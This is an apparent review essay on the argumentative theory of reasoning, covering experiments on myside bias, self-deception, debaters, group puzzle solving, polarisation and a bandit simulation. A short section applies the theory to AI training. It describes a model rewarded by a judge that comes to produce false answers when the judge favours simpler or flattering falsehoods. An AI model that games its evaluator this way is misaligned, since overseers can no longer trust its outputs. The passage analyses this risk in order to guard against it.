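In a commentary published with Mercier and Sperber's article, the cognitive scientist Jean-Louis Dessalles agreed that reasoning is for arguing but objected to the idea that it evolved to improve what people collectively know. He argued that natural selection acts on individuals, and shared knowledge is not a trait of any individual. He thinks people argue to advertise how good they are at detecting lies and errors. Mercier and Sperber replied that on their theory, too, the benefits go to individuals, who persuade others or avoid being misled. They compared reasoning to a crow's tail, which is drab but works, rather than a peacock's, because people who wanted to show off would look for impressive arguments, whereas most people use the first passable one they think of.

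The psychologists John Opfer and Vladimir Sloutsky doubted that argument would select for good reasoning, because sound arguments take effort to construct and follow, emotional appeals take less, and poor reasoners can't tell valid arguments from invalid ones. They cited a study in which one puppet said that there was a sticker in a box and another said that there wasn't. Nearly all the four- and five-year-olds who watched failed to notice the contradiction. Mercier and Sperber replied that emotional appeals help speakers only as long as listeners yield to them, and that listeners who want to be well informed do better to reason. They are right about what listeners need, but their reply doesn't establish how often listeners manage to reason, and their theory depends on listeners doing so fairly often.

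Godfrey-Smith and another philosopher, Kritika Yegnashankaran, suggested that reasoning is a tool for private thought that takes the form of an inner conversation, an idea they drew from the Russian psychologist Lev Vygotsky. They also saw a tension in the theory, because if reasoning is for persuading, discussion should make people quicker to defend what they already thought, yet people in groups do change their minds. Mercier and Sperber answered that changing one's mind for good reasons is half of what reasoning is for, and said they had written less about listeners only because there was less research on them. They also asked why a tool for private thought should work like a conversation, when programmers who build reasoning systems seldom design them that way.

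Jonathan Evans, who defends the classical account, was willing to grant that reasoning evolved for argument. But a trait that evolved for one purpose can come to serve another. He pointed out that political leaders have refrained from using nuclear weapons against their enemies since 1945, presumably because they could foresee the results. Mercier and Sperber accept that reasoning can have such uses, and insist only that argument is its main function. So even if reasoning evolved for argument, that doesn't settle whether it tracks truth today.

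### What this means for any learner

The theory's logic doesn't require the speaker to be human. When a model is rewarded according to a judge's verdict, the model has the speaker's role and the judge has the listener's.

Suppose half of a model's answers are true, and a round of training multiplies the probability of each answer in proportion to how often the judge accepts answers of that kind. If the judge accepts 90% of true answers and 10% of false ones, the share of true answers rises from 50% to 90%. If the judge accepts 90% of true answers and 60% of false ones, it rises only to 60%. If the judge accepts both equally often, the share stays at 50%. If the judge accepts false answers slightly more often, perhaps because they are simpler or more flattering, the share of true answers falls with every round.

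The evaluating side therefore needs its own pressure to improve. Believing a falsehood often harms a person, and people take turns speaking and listening, so those who learn to argue also have reason to learn to check arguments. A judge in a training run may lose nothing by being fooled. If developers train only the model that argues, its arguments keep adapting while the judge's standards stay fixed, and the arms race that Mercier and Sperber describe has only one side. To train the judge too, developers would have to reward it for accepting true claims and rejecting false ones, which requires at least some questions whose answers they already know.

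## The view that reasoning serves persuasion and reputation

The argumentative theory depends on listeners losing something when they accept a falsehood, but many audiences lose little or nothing. A voter who believes a false claim about tariffs hardly suffers for it, and a friend who hears your side of a quarrel may care more about staying your friend than about who was right. If reasoning earned our ancestors the approval of audiences like these, selection would have made us good advocates. Truth would still help sometimes, as a true alibi helps a defence lawyer, but nothing would correct our reasoning when a false conclusion pleased people more.

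### Verdict first, reasons afterwards

In one story, a brother and sister on holiday decide to sleep together, once. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people who hear this story immediately say it was wrong, and then look for reasons. They mention inbreeding until they remember the contraception, or emotional harm even though there was none in the story. Many end up saying they can't explain why but just know it's wrong.

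*The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) argues that moral verdicts usually come from quick intuitions. People start reasoning when somebody asks them to justify a verdict, and they then defend it as a lawyer defends a client. In Haidt's model, their reasons influence other people mostly by triggering new intuitions in them, and often a speaker can influence others without giving reasons. If a friend tells you that Robert treated her badly, you will probably take her word for it, unless Robert is your friend too.

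In this account, people's allies reward them for agreeing. Haidt thinks it would be strange if moral judgment had evolved mainly for accuracy, because siding with one's enemies against one's friends can be disastrous. He cites an experiment in which people expected to discuss an issue with a partner whose opinion they knew, and their own opinions moved towards the partner's before the conversation began.

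The holiday story is weaker evidence than it looks. It has no agreed right answer, so it can't show that people reason their way to false beliefs. Haidt also designed it to remove the usual objections to incest, and someone could have good general reasons for the taboo and still be unable to say what is wrong with an exception. The psychologist Cordelia Fine argues in *Is the Emotional Dog Wagging Its Rational Tail, or Chasing It?* that an automatic verdict may come from earlier reasoning that has become a habit. Haidt accepts that people sometimes override a weak intuition by reasoning, and he offers his model as a plausible alternative rather than an established fact.

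Mercier and Sperber cite Haidt's account of moral reasoning as very similar to their own. Like him, they think speakers argue for a side, as lawyers do, but they have more confidence than he does in listeners' ability to evaluate arguments.

### Deceiving oneself to deceive others

Von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, argue that self-deception evolved because it helps people deceive others. A liar has to hide her nerves and keep track of two versions of events. Someone who believes the falsehood has to do neither, and if others find out, she can honestly say she was mistaken. Von Hippel and Trivers also argue that people who think too well of themselves display more confidence than they should, which brings them social advantages.

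Here the reward comes from listeners who watch the speaker for signs of insincerity. Accuracy doesn't affect the reward because these listeners don't check whether the claim is true.

This is a better case for useful false beliefs than the example of the animal that hears a rustle in the grass, because that animal did just as well with an accurate belief and a cautious rule. In *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception*, the psychologist Steven Pinker makes a similar objection to the idea that false beliefs are useful for motivating ourselves, but he accepts that self-deception can be useful when an audience is trying to detect deception. If other people can partly read what I believe, changing only my behaviour won't fool them.

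Self-deception also sounds paradoxical, since the same person has to both know the truth and be ignorant of it. Von Hippel and Trivers answer that the mind isn't fully unified, so the truth may survive in unconscious memories or attitudes while the person consciously believes something more convenient.

Several laboratory experiments fit the theory. In *Persuasion and self-persuasion* (Imperfect Cognitions, 2020), researchers summarise their experiment in which people took an intelligence test and then bet money on how well they had done. Those who knew they could earn money by persuading others of their ability were more confident. Higher confidence induced by the experimenters also made people more persuasive, both in what they said and how they came across. *Strategically delusional* (Soldà, Ke and colleagues, 2020) also found that people who expected to persuade others overrated their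 own performance and looked for information in ways likely to bring them good news.

But the theory assumes that listeners are good at catching liars. A 2006 meta-analysis by the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that people told lies from truths about 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. If listeners can barely detect conscious lies, speakers gain little by believing their own. A defender can reply that strangers in a laboratory have less information than neighbours, who can ask questions and remember the answers. That is plausible, but experiments have found little evidence of the skill the theory depends on.

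### What happened to the debaters

In most arguments people defend what they already believe, so it's hard to tell whether arguing changed their beliefs. Competitive debating avoids this because organisers assign sides at random. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, ran experiments at four international tournaments, two in person in Munich and Rotterdam and two online. They surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries about 19 motions.

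The debaters learned their side, had 15 minutes to prepare without doing any research, and then answered a survey just before the debate. They answered another straight after it, an hour or so later, before they knew the result. The surveys measured three things:

- **Beliefs about facts.** Debaters gave the probability that a statement was true, where its truth would help one side. For a motion regretting freedom of movement in the EU, one statement was that over 35% of UK respondents to a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for the UK.
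- **Confidence in the case.** They gave the probability that their motion's supporters would win most of the parallel debates. Their own debate didn't count, so a high opinion of their own skill was no reason for a high answer.
- **Attitudes.** They divided up to €10 between a neutral charity and one aligned with a side of the motion, choosing from nine possible splits.

Before anyone knew the motions, the two groups had the same average beliefs about the facts. After the 15 minutes of preparation, those arguing for the motion put the probability of facts that favoured it 7.2 percentage points higher than those arguing against it did. The gap in confidence was 5.9 points. The gap in donations was only about a tenth of one step and could easily have been due to chance.

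The debate didn't clearly undo any of this. The gap on facts fell to 5.1 points afterwards, but the fall could be due to chance. The experiment had a 79% chance of detecting a fall by half, so a smaller one could have gone undetected. At the online tournaments, where the researchers measured confidence before and after the debate, the gap in confidence went from 6.9 points to 7.9. The gap in donations grew to a fifth of a step. On the second day of the online tournaments, the debaters still showed about 80% of the post-debate gap on facts.

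The debaters had listened to the other side, though. Online, the average debater could name 2.8 arguments for the other side before the debate and 3.5 after it. A disagreement along political lines also shrank. Before the debates, debaters whose politics matched the motion rated the facts on its side 4.6 points more probable than other debaters did, and afterwards only 1.4 points more. Many of the debaters had just argued against their own politics. So hearing both sides seems to have brought people together much more on questions where they had no position to defend that day than on questions where they did.

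These effects are modest, and their average across the three measures was about a fifth of the average in comparable laboratory studies. Schwardmann and colleagues think this difference may reflect the polarising topics that laboratories choose and journals' tendency to publish large effects. More experienced debaters did better on one measure, with a gap on facts of about 4 points compared with about 10 among the less experienced, but the two groups showed similar gaps in confidence.

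A larger prize for accuracy did not clearly make the debaters more accurate. If a debater gave a statement probability $q$, the chance of winning the prize was $1-(1-q)^2$ if the statement was true and $1-q^2$ if it was false. Online, the prize was €5 for some answers and €50 for others. The larger prize made no visible difference to beliefs about facts. It seemed to reduce the gap in confidence from 9 points to 5, but this could have been chance.

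This is a weaker test than a tenfold increase suggests. Under this rule, someone who thinks a statement is 70% likely but answers 77% lowers their chance of winning by only $0.07^2$, or half a percentage point. With a €50 prize, that costs them 25 cents on average if the organisers draw that answer for payment, and nothing otherwise. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate a larger cost, about €2, by comparing debaters with the adjudicators, who had no side. But the adjudicators may also have known more. The experiment can't show what people would believe if their savings depended on it.

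The results help answer one of Dogramaci's objections to the argumentative theory, that a bias towards what people already believe doesn't help them persuade others of what suits them. The debaters' beliefs moved towards the position it suited them to defend.

Whether the debaters deceived themselves is less clear. On average, they thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. A person who does this and then forgets how one-sided the search was will end up with a skewed belief without secretly knowing the truth. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that the lopsided arguments account for 14% of the gap on facts and 44% of the gap in confidence, which leaves much of both gaps unexplained. The title of a later paper on the same question, *Self-persuasion does not imply self-deception* (Zhang and Rand, 2025), sums up the distinction well.

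There is also only weak evidence that believing in their side helped debaters win. Adjudicators gave slightly higher scores to debaters whose earlier beliefs matched their assigned side, but the difference was not statistically significant at the conventional level.

### Loyalty and the demand for excuses

The legal scholar Dan Kahan uses the term identity-protective cognition for assessing evidence in whatever way keeps you in good standing with your group. Suppose that a bad climate policy would cost a woman $10,000, and that her vote has one chance in ten million of deciding which policy wins. If she votes for the bad policy because she is wrong about the climate, her mistake costs her a tenth of a cent on average. If her family and colleagues share a view on the subject, disagreeing with them would harm her far more. The group rewards her loyalty, and she has little incentive to be accurate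 because the harm from her error is spread over everyone.

Kahan's theory suggests that people who reason well should be better at protecting their group's beliefs. In an experiment he and his colleagues published in 2017, participants interpreted a small table of invented results. When the table was about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers did better. When it was about a ban on carrying concealed handguns, they did better mainly if the right answer suited their politics. But in 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand reported no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large American sample. The experienced debaters also distorted the facts less than the others did, which is another reason to doubt that skill generally makes the bias worse.

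In *The Marketplace of Rationalizations* (2022), the philosopher Dan Williams argues that people can't simply decide to believe what they would like to believe, because they also need reasons that seem good enough. When many people want to hold the same belief, commentators and media outlets compete to supply those reasons, and their audiences reward them with money, attention and status. In the market Williams describes, people are looking for ways to rationalise the attitudes they already have rather than for new beliefs, a distinction also raised about the "marketplace of ideas" in the Hear This Idea interview *Dan Williams on How Persuasion Works*.

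Competition in such a market improves the rationalisations but not the conclusions they support, because the customers have already chosen those. Sellers still have some reason to be accurate, since a crude invention may embarrass the buyer in front of a sceptical colleague. A true but unrepresentative story about one criminal immigrant is therefore a better product than a made-up statistic. So we should expect the rationalisations to contain many facts that are accurate but selected in a misleading way.

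### How hard people are to fool

Mercier's *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) argues that epistemic vigilance makes people much less gullible than most of us suppose, so a persuader usually needs either their trust or sound reasons. As people came to depend more on communication, they became both more open to information and more careful about it.

Much of Mercier's evidence is that mass persuasion fails. Propaganda works best on people who already agree with it, and advertising and election campaigns have small effects. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments, and their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising have zero effect on which candidate Americans choose in general elections. Mercier also doubts that people hold many false beliefs in the way they hold ordinary ones. Plenty of Americans endorsed the rumour that a Washington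 pizzeria was hiding abused children. One man went there with a rifle, as you might expect of someone who really believed it, but almost nobody else did anything so drastic.

Speakers seem to share some of Mercier's confidence in audiences. *Why Don't People Lie More?* reports that people expect the truth to be more persuasive than lies in everyday life. This expectation could keep them honest even where it is wrong, as it may well be in some cases. When students recorded true and false accounts of news events, with a financial incentive to be believed, they misjudged how persuasive their false videos were.

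However, if campaigns rarely change votes, that shows only that voters are hard to persuade. No one could fool or correct an audience that rejected every unwelcome message, and we can't tell from small average effects whether voters are like that.

Mercier also agrees with part of the opposing case. He thinks many false rumours spread because they justify something people already wanted to do or say, which is close to Williams's view of the market. People who wanted such a justification and got it haven't been fooled.

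What remains in dispute is how well audiences check what they hear, and that depends partly on who pays for mistakes. Checking is worth the trouble when

$$qL > c,$$

where $q$ is the chance that the claim is false and that checking would reveal it, $L$ is what the listener would lose by believing it, and $c$ is the cost of checking. Suppose a used car has a 30% chance of a hidden fault that would cost $2,000 to repair. The buyer stands to lose $600 on average, so she should pay a mechanic $100 to look for it. The same woman stands to lose a tenth of a cent by being wrong about the climate, which doesn't justify even a minute's reading. She is a demanding audience for the car dealer and an easy one for the politician she already likes.

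What the speaker stands to lose by being wrong also matters. If a mechanic says that the clutch is fine and it fails in a month, he may lose a customer. A commentator who says that the economy would have collapsed under the other party doesn't run that risk, because nobody will find out whether he was right.

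## What experiments show about myside bias and arguing in groups

In a study published in 1985, the education researcher David Perkins asked 320 people for their views, and their reasons, on questions such as whether a five-cent deposit on bottles and cans would reduce litter. They gave far more reasons for their own side than for the other, and many stopped once they had an argument that made what Perkins called "superficial sense". Students finishing high school, college or graduate school did barely better than those just starting.

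For her 1991 book *The Skills of Argument*, the psychologist Deanna Kuhn interviewed 160 people, from teenagers to those in their sixties. She asked them why released prisoners return to crime, why children fail at school and what causes unemployment. She also asked how they knew, and what someone who disagreed might say. On a typical question, fewer than half offered real evidence. Many of the others told a plausible story about how their favoured cause might work and treated it as proof.

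People who give one-sided reasons may simply assume that nobody wants the other side's. Maggie Toplak and Keith Stanovich avoided this problem in *Associations between myside bias on an informal reasoning task* (2003) by asking 112 undergraduates for arguments both for and against their own position on three issues. The students still produced more arguments for their own side on every issue. Cognitive ability made no difference to the bias, but students in later years of university showed less of it, a more encouraging result than Perkins's. Students who were very one-sided on one issue weren't especially one-sided on the others, which suggests the bias depends more on how a person feels about the topic than on a general habit of mind.

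Stanovich and Richard West found much the same when people judged a policy. In an experiment published in 2008, they told some Americans that a certain German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill people in the other vehicle in a crash, and asked whether the United States should ban it. More than three quarters said yes. They gave others the same facts about the Ford Explorer and asked whether Germany should ban it. Only about half said yes. Students with high scores on the SAT, an American college entrance test, were as biased as those with low scores. Mercier cites studies in which the best reasoners, or the people who knew most, were the most biased.

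If reasoning were mainly for correcting one's own mistakes, better reasoners should be less biased. A weak relation between reasoning ability and bias is easier to explain if reasoning is for defending a side, whether to reach a good joint decision or to please an audience.

### Judging your own argument as someone else's

If the argumentative theory is right that people treat their own arguments differently from other people's, they should reject some of their own when they think someone else wrote them. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) used a trick to test this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*.

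In one experiment, 237 people solved five short logic problems online and explained each answer. In a typical problem of this kind, a shop sells apples among other fruit, and none of the apples are organic. The solver has to say what follows for certain about whether the shop's fruit is organic, and the correct answer is that some of it isn't. The participants then saw each problem again, with their own earlier answer and another person's answer and argument, and could change their minds. On one problem, the experimenters falsely told each participant that he or she had given a different answer, and presented the participant's real answer and argument as another person's.

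Afterwards 53% said they had noticed. Of the 108 who hadn't, 56% rejected their own argument. They were also fairly discerning, rejecting 66% of their arguments for wrong answers but only 41% of those for right ones. The share with the right answer rose from 41% to 62%. Choosing at random would have raised it to 50%, because everyone now had one right answer and one wrong one to choose from, but the rise beyond that is a real improvement.

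The 41% rejected a sound argument without realising it was their own, and kept a wrong answer they mistakenly believed they had given. So people may judge other people's arguments better than their own and still favour whatever they take to be their own side.

In a second experiment, 174 people gave a quick answer, then had to justify it and could change it. Of the 164 whose answers the researchers analysed, 141 kept their first answer, and people were about as likely to abandon a right answer (13%) as a wrong one (17%). Having to find reasons did almost nothing to correct them. When the experimenters repeated the trick, the people who did not notice it rejected 69% of their own arguments for wrong answers and 43% of their own arguments for right answers.

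Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* raises a doubt about these results. The researchers excluded the people who spotted the trick, and those people tended to have done well on the problems, so perhaps the rest weren't paying attention. Inattention could explain why they failed to recognise their own words, but not why they rejected the bad arguments more often than the good ones.

These experiments are the best evidence for the asymmetry that Mercier and Sperber predict. On the classical account, people should catch mistakes while they look for reasons, but the participants caught very few. A pure persuasion account explains the lazy justifications, but not why people become more discerning when they privately judge a stranger's argument.

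### Bias or reasonable doubt?

Some psychologists think researchers are too quick to call people biased. Ulrike Hahn and Adam Harris argued in 2014 that, in many demonstrations of bias, researchers never say what an unbiased person would have done. A scientist who doubts a surprising result, for instance, may be reasoning well.

The same defence may cover the readers who found more faults in the death-penalty studies they disagreed with. Imagine one who is 90% sure that the death penalty deters crime. She thinks that half of such studies are sound, and always give the right answer, while the other half are no better than a coin toss. When a study reports that there is no deterrent effect, the chance that it is sound is

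$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 0.17.$$

If the same kind of study had reported a deterrent effect, the chance would have been 64%. So an ideal reasoner would also think much more highly of the study she agrees with.

But the unwelcome study should still lower her confidence from 90% to 75%. It should also lower an opponent's confidence in the same claim, from 10% to about 4%. After one study of each kind, both should be back where they started. In the original experiment, from 1979, people read one of each kind and said they had become surer of their own side. On these assumptions, reasonable use of prior beliefs doesn't explain that. However, the experimenters asked people how far their views had shifted, which is less reliable than measuring the views before and after.

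Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand made a related criticism of political experiments in 2020. When Democrats and Republicans react differently to the same evidence, researchers often attribute the difference to party loyalty. But the two groups usually start with different beliefs about the facts and about which sources to trust, so they could react differently even if both were trying to be accurate. In *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning*, Gabriel and O'Connor (2026) give the example of someone who resists data showing that vaccines are safe because they have good reason not to trust the medical establishment.

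This criticism weakens much of the evidence that people evaluate arguments unfairly. That favours the argumentative theory, which predicts fair evaluation, over the view that people mainly protect their standing. The criticism applies much less to the evidence that people produce one-sided arguments. A strong prior belief doesn't justify thinking of fewer arguments against your own view when an experimenter has just asked you for them, and it can't explain why debaters come to believe a side the organisers picked at random.

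### Truth wins

In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil gave Wason's card puzzle to 143 undergraduates. Three of the 32 who worked alone (9%) chose the right cards. The others worked in 20 groups of five or six, and 15 of the groups (75%) got it right. Ten of the 20 groups discussed the puzzle from the start, and seven of them solved it. In the other ten, the students first tried the puzzle alone, and eight of these groups solved it. Mercier and Sperber's 2011 review gives the figures as about 10% and 80%, which slightly overstates the groups' overall success rate.

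Groups have an advantage over individuals because any one member might know the answer. If 9% of students can solve the puzzle alone, the chance that a group of five has at least one solver is $1 - 0.91^5$, or 38%, and for a group of six it is 43%. So even if every solver convinced everyone else, only about eight of the 20 groups should have succeeded. In the other seven groups that succeeded, people most likely found the answer together.

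In the usual pattern, which psychologists call "truth wins," the group adopts one member's answer if that member has understood the problem. This happens on many problems with a demonstrably correct answer.

In *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, Mercier, Trouche and colleagues asked people in six studies to solve the card puzzle and to guess how well individuals and groups would do. Laypeople, managers and even psychologists who study reasoning all underestimated the gain from discussion. This fits slightly awkwardly with the theory that reasoning is for arguing, though people can have a useful habit without knowing why it is useful.

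### Is it really the argument?

The right answer could spread through a group for reasons other than argument. People who are right may sound more confident or have more prestige, or everyone may try harder in company. If the answer spread mainly because of confidence or prestige, truth-wins experiments would be poor evidence for the argumentative theory, since people would be following whoever impressed them.

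Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, tested the role of confidence in several ways. In one test, they gave 42 students in Paris three problems like the bat and ball, then showed them another student's argument. The arguments were printed, which removed tone of voice, and the researchers chose ones without phrases such as "it's obvious". Students with a wrong answer switched in 18 of the 40 cases where they read an argument for the right one, while students with the right answer switched in none of the 35 cases where they read an argument for a wrong one.

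The next experiment used a harder puzzle. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people say that you can't tell, because you don't know whether Linda is married.

Of 166 people who answered "you can't tell", 65 (39%) changed their minds after reading one short argument for the right answer, and 62 of those 65 could then explain it correctly. More confident people were no more stubborn, since 42% of the more confident half switched, against 36% of the less confident half, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers changed the question so that "you can't tell" was correct and the same argument was invalid, only one person in 26 was persuaded by it.

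In one experiment, 98 Swiss students tried the Linda puzzle alone and then in small groups. Among those the researchers analysed, the share with the right answer rose from 22% to 63%. In 11 groups at least one member was right at the start, and all 11 adopted the right answer. In five of them one person convinced everyone else, and in four the most confident member had the wrong answer at first. Three more groups found the answer although nobody had it at first. The researchers left out one group that had a correct member but settled on "you can't tell". Its members had raised the reasonable objection that widowed people may not count as either married or unmarried.

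Groups can still adopt a wrong answer because the person who holds it is more confident. In a 1997 study by Paul Zarnoth and Janet Sniezek, pairs worked on easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs gave the right answer when the more confident partner was right, but seven of 12 gave the wrong answer when that partner was wrong.

Trouche and colleagues saw something similar when they gave three arithmetic problems to 151 French ten-year-olds. On two of the problems, 14 of the 15 groups with a correct member got the right answer. The third was a version of an old puzzle in which a man buys a horse for \$60, sells it for \$70, buys it back for \$80 and sells it for \$90, making \$20 in all. Only eight of the 13 groups with a correct member solved it. In four groups the children with the wrong answer were more confident on average than those with the right one, and their answer won in three. Trouche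 and colleagues suggest that some children who understood the problem found it hard to contradict a confident classmate. So a group may reject an answer that can be clearly proved if the person who has it is reluctant to argue for it.

There is less evidence on deference, but it agrees with most of the results on confidence. Mercier and Sperber (2019) describe an experiment in which people received equally strong arguments from sources they trusted or distrusted, and the source didn't seem to affect how they rated the arguments. Mercier and Sperber do expect the source to affect how hard listeners try to understand an argument, which could matter a great deal outside a laboratory.

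In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier compared large groups whose members could talk with groups whose members could only show each other their answers. The right answer spread through the groups that talked, but little or not at all through the silent ones. If people simply copied one another, seeing the others' answers should have been enough.

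Motivation is an unlikely explanation, because the people in the silent groups had company too. The Parisian students and the online participants had no group to impress, and many still changed their minds. Money also seems to be a poor substitute for argument. In 2001 the economists Martin Jones and Robert Sugden adapted the card puzzle so that people paid for information before making a decision, and found a strong bias towards buying and using information that could confirm the hypothesis.

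These experiments favour the argumentative theory over the other two views, at least for puzzles. People fail the puzzles alone but solve them in discussion, usually because the argument convinces them. But nobody in these experiments had a reputation or a political loyalty tied to the answer "you can't tell".

### Questions without a proof

The psychologist Patrick Laughlin set out conditions for a group to adopt the correct answer. People must be able to demonstrate that the answer is correct using ideas they share, and the person who has it must have the ability, willingness and time to do so. When the group lacks the necessary ideas, discussion can make its answers worse. In a 1993 study by Iris Levin and Sara Druyan, groups of schoolchildren did worse after discussing a physics problem that depended on the difference between ordinary speed and speed of rotation. Trouche and colleagues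 think the arguments for the wrong answer may have been better, given what 13-year-olds know.

Many practical questions have a right answer that nobody present can prove. Mercier and Claidière (2021), in *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?*, included questions of this kind in an experiment with 1,958 visitors to a science festival in 11 French towns. The visitors sat in groups of about 20 to more than 200 people. They thought about one problem in silence for five minutes, then spent ten minutes discussing it with the people sitting around them.

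Discussion greatly improved people's answers to the two logic problems. The share answering correctly rose from 12% to 84% on the Linda puzzle, and from 41% to 91% on a version of the bat and ball problem. The number of groups in which most people had the right answer rose from two of the 13 to all 13.

The two factual questions were how many goals players scored in the 2010 football World Cup (145) and how many lifts the Empire State Building has (73). Discussion made individual guesses more accurate on both. The average error fell from 96 to 52 for the goals and from 55 to 48 for the lifts, though 48 is still about two-thirds of the correct answer.

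Whether the crowd as a whole became wiser is a separate question, because the average of many guesses can be very good even when the guesses are bad. For any set of guesses,

$$\text{average squared error} = \text{squared error of the average} + \text{variance}.$$

If the correct answer is 145 goals and two people guess 45 and 245, each is wrong by 100 but their average is exactly right. If they then talk and both settle on 145, their individual errors disappear but the average stays the same. On the World Cup question, most of the gain came from guesses moving closer together in this way, and the group averages got better in two groups and worse in two. On the lifts question, most people had guessed too low, discussion raised the guesses, and the average improved in all six groups.

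Opinions converged, as expected, because the experimenters had told people to try to reach a consensus. But in nine of the ten groups, people moved further towards the truth than towards their group's original average, which suggests that they were exchanging reasons and not just averaging their estimates. For example, someone who knows that the tournament had 64 matches, and that a match usually has two or three goals, can argue for a total between 128 and 192.

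This way of breaking a question into parts is called Fermi estimation. Stafford's *The wisdom of deliberative crowds* summarises research in which experimenters told some groups to use it. Those groups' estimates were better by 0.26 standard deviations, so a typical group using the method would beat about 60% of the others. People who used the method alone didn't get the same benefit. The effect is small, but it supports the idea that people reason better together than alone, even when nobody can prove the answer.

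### When everyone already agrees

*Reasoning and Argumentation*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, concludes that discussion helps most when people have common incentives but disagree. When they agree, group polarisation often occurs, meaning that people who lean one way come out of the discussion leaning further the same way.

In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together about 60 citizens of Colorado in ten small groups. Half the groups came from Boulder, which is mostly liberal, and half from Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative. The groups discussed a climate treaty, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. In private answers afterwards, the people from Boulder were more liberal than before and the people from Colorado Springs were more conservative. Members of the same group had also become more alike in their views.

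Becoming more extreme isn't always a mistake. Imagine five jurors who were undecided until each saw a different piece of evidence, and who are each now 70% sure that the defendant is guilty. If the pieces are independent, then pooling them gives odds of

$$\left(\tfrac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^5 \approx 69 \text{ to } 1,$$

so they should all become nearly 99% sure. But if all five had read the same newspaper report, the discussion would tell them nothing new and they should stay at 70%. Like-minded people often share their sources, and if each has looked mainly for reasons on one side, the pooled reasons are a lopsided sample. Polarisation is a failure of reasoning to the extent that people forget this and treat every argument as fresh evidence.

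Both the argumentative theory and the reputation view predict polarisation, the first because unexamined arguments for the shared opinion pile up, and the second because people discover what the group approves of and move towards it. Daniel Isenberg reviewed the experiments in 1986 and concluded that both processes occur but that the arguments usually have the larger effect, which modestly favours the argumentative theory. It also means that exchanging arguments, which makes a divided group accurate, can make a group overconfident when its members already agree.

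### What nobody mentions

A group can also fail because its members keep useful facts to themselves. In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose between three candidates for student president, one of whom was the best on paper. When everyone had all the information, more than four in five groups chose that candidate. In other groups, each student was told only some of the best candidate's strengths and so preferred someone else, though the group together still had all the information. Fewer than one in four of these groups chose the best candidate.

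The students talked mostly about facts they all already knew. A 2012 meta-analysis of 65 such studies by Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod found that groups whose information was split among members were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full information.

The argumentative theory explains part of this. If nobody starts out in favour of the best candidate, nobody argues for her, and a student who knows one of her strengths has no reason to mention it. But the theory doesn't explain why facts that everybody knows come up so often, since repeating them is a weak way to persuade people. Gwen Wittenbaum and her colleagues found a likely reason in 1999. People thought better of themselves and of each other when they exchanged information that both already had. Here the evidence favours the view that people reason for approval, because mentioning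 familiar facts makes a speaker seem well informed, while mentioning facts that nobody can confirm is risky.

### A model of stubborn learners

Philosophers of science have long suspected that a community benefits from having a few people who won't give up on an unpopular idea. Gabriel and O'Connor simulated this. Each member of a group repeatedly chooses between two arms of a slot machine. Arm B pays out 50% of the time and arm A 49.9%, but the members don't know these rates. In every round, each member pulls the arm she currently thinks is better 1,000 times, then tells everyone the result. If she has seen an arm succeed $\alpha$ times and fail $\beta$ times, she estimates that it pays out $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$ of the time.

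The problem is hard because B yields only one more success than A per 1,000 pulls, while luck typically moves the count by about 16. If B has a bad run early on, everyone may switch to A, and the group will never discover its mistake because nobody is testing B any more.

Gabriel and O'Connor then made the members biased. Everyone still learns from her own results, but she accepts another member's result only with probability

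$$p_{\text{accept}} = \lambda^t,$$

where $\lambda$ is how probable she thought that exact result was and $t$ is the strength of her bias. At $t = 0$ she accepts everything. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, she accepts the result 56% of the time at $t = 0.25$ and 32% of the time at $t = 0.5$.

Biased groups settled on the better arm more often than unbiased ones, and the advantage grew with $t$ up to 0.75, the highest value in these simulations. Members who preferred B didn't abandon it after a few bad results from other people, so the group kept testing both arms until the evidence was clear. But biased groups could take much longer to agree. All the unbiased groups had agreed after 10,000 rounds, while a few of the most biased ones still hadn't after 30,000. A group that needs a decent answer soon may do better without the bias.

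A stronger bias does lasting harm. When Gabriel and O'Connor made members reject every result that seemed too improbable, instead of just accepting such results less often, some supporters of A ignored all the data that could have changed their minds. The group then split permanently, with some members continuing to pull the worse arm.

The model fits the argumentative theory poorly. The members of its groups never argue, and they report their own results honestly and are biased only when they receive other people's, which is the reverse of what Mercier and Sperber predict.

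The bias in the model is not quite a bias towards one's own view, because it can also make members ignore most results that agree with them. Any exact count out of 1,000 is improbable, so $\lambda$ is always small. By the formula, at $t = 0.5$, a member who is certain that an arm pays half the time accepts a report that it paid exactly 500 times only about 16% of the time. Gabriel and O'Connor cite work arguing that anything that keeps opinions diverse, including less communication or distrust between groups, can have the same benefit.

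The model also doesn't resolve Dessalles's objection that natural selection acts on individuals. A biased member helps her group by continuing to test an arm that looks worse, but she loses out whenever it really is worse. A less stubborn member could copy the group's final answer without that loss. And a group that can assign some members to keep testing B doesn't need the bias at all.

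## What theory says about whether truth wins arguments

In the group experiments, groups usually settled on the right answer when someone could prove it and nobody gained by defending a wrong one. Economists and computer scientists have studied a harder case, in which speakers benefit whenever the judge agrees with them and the judge can't check everything they say.

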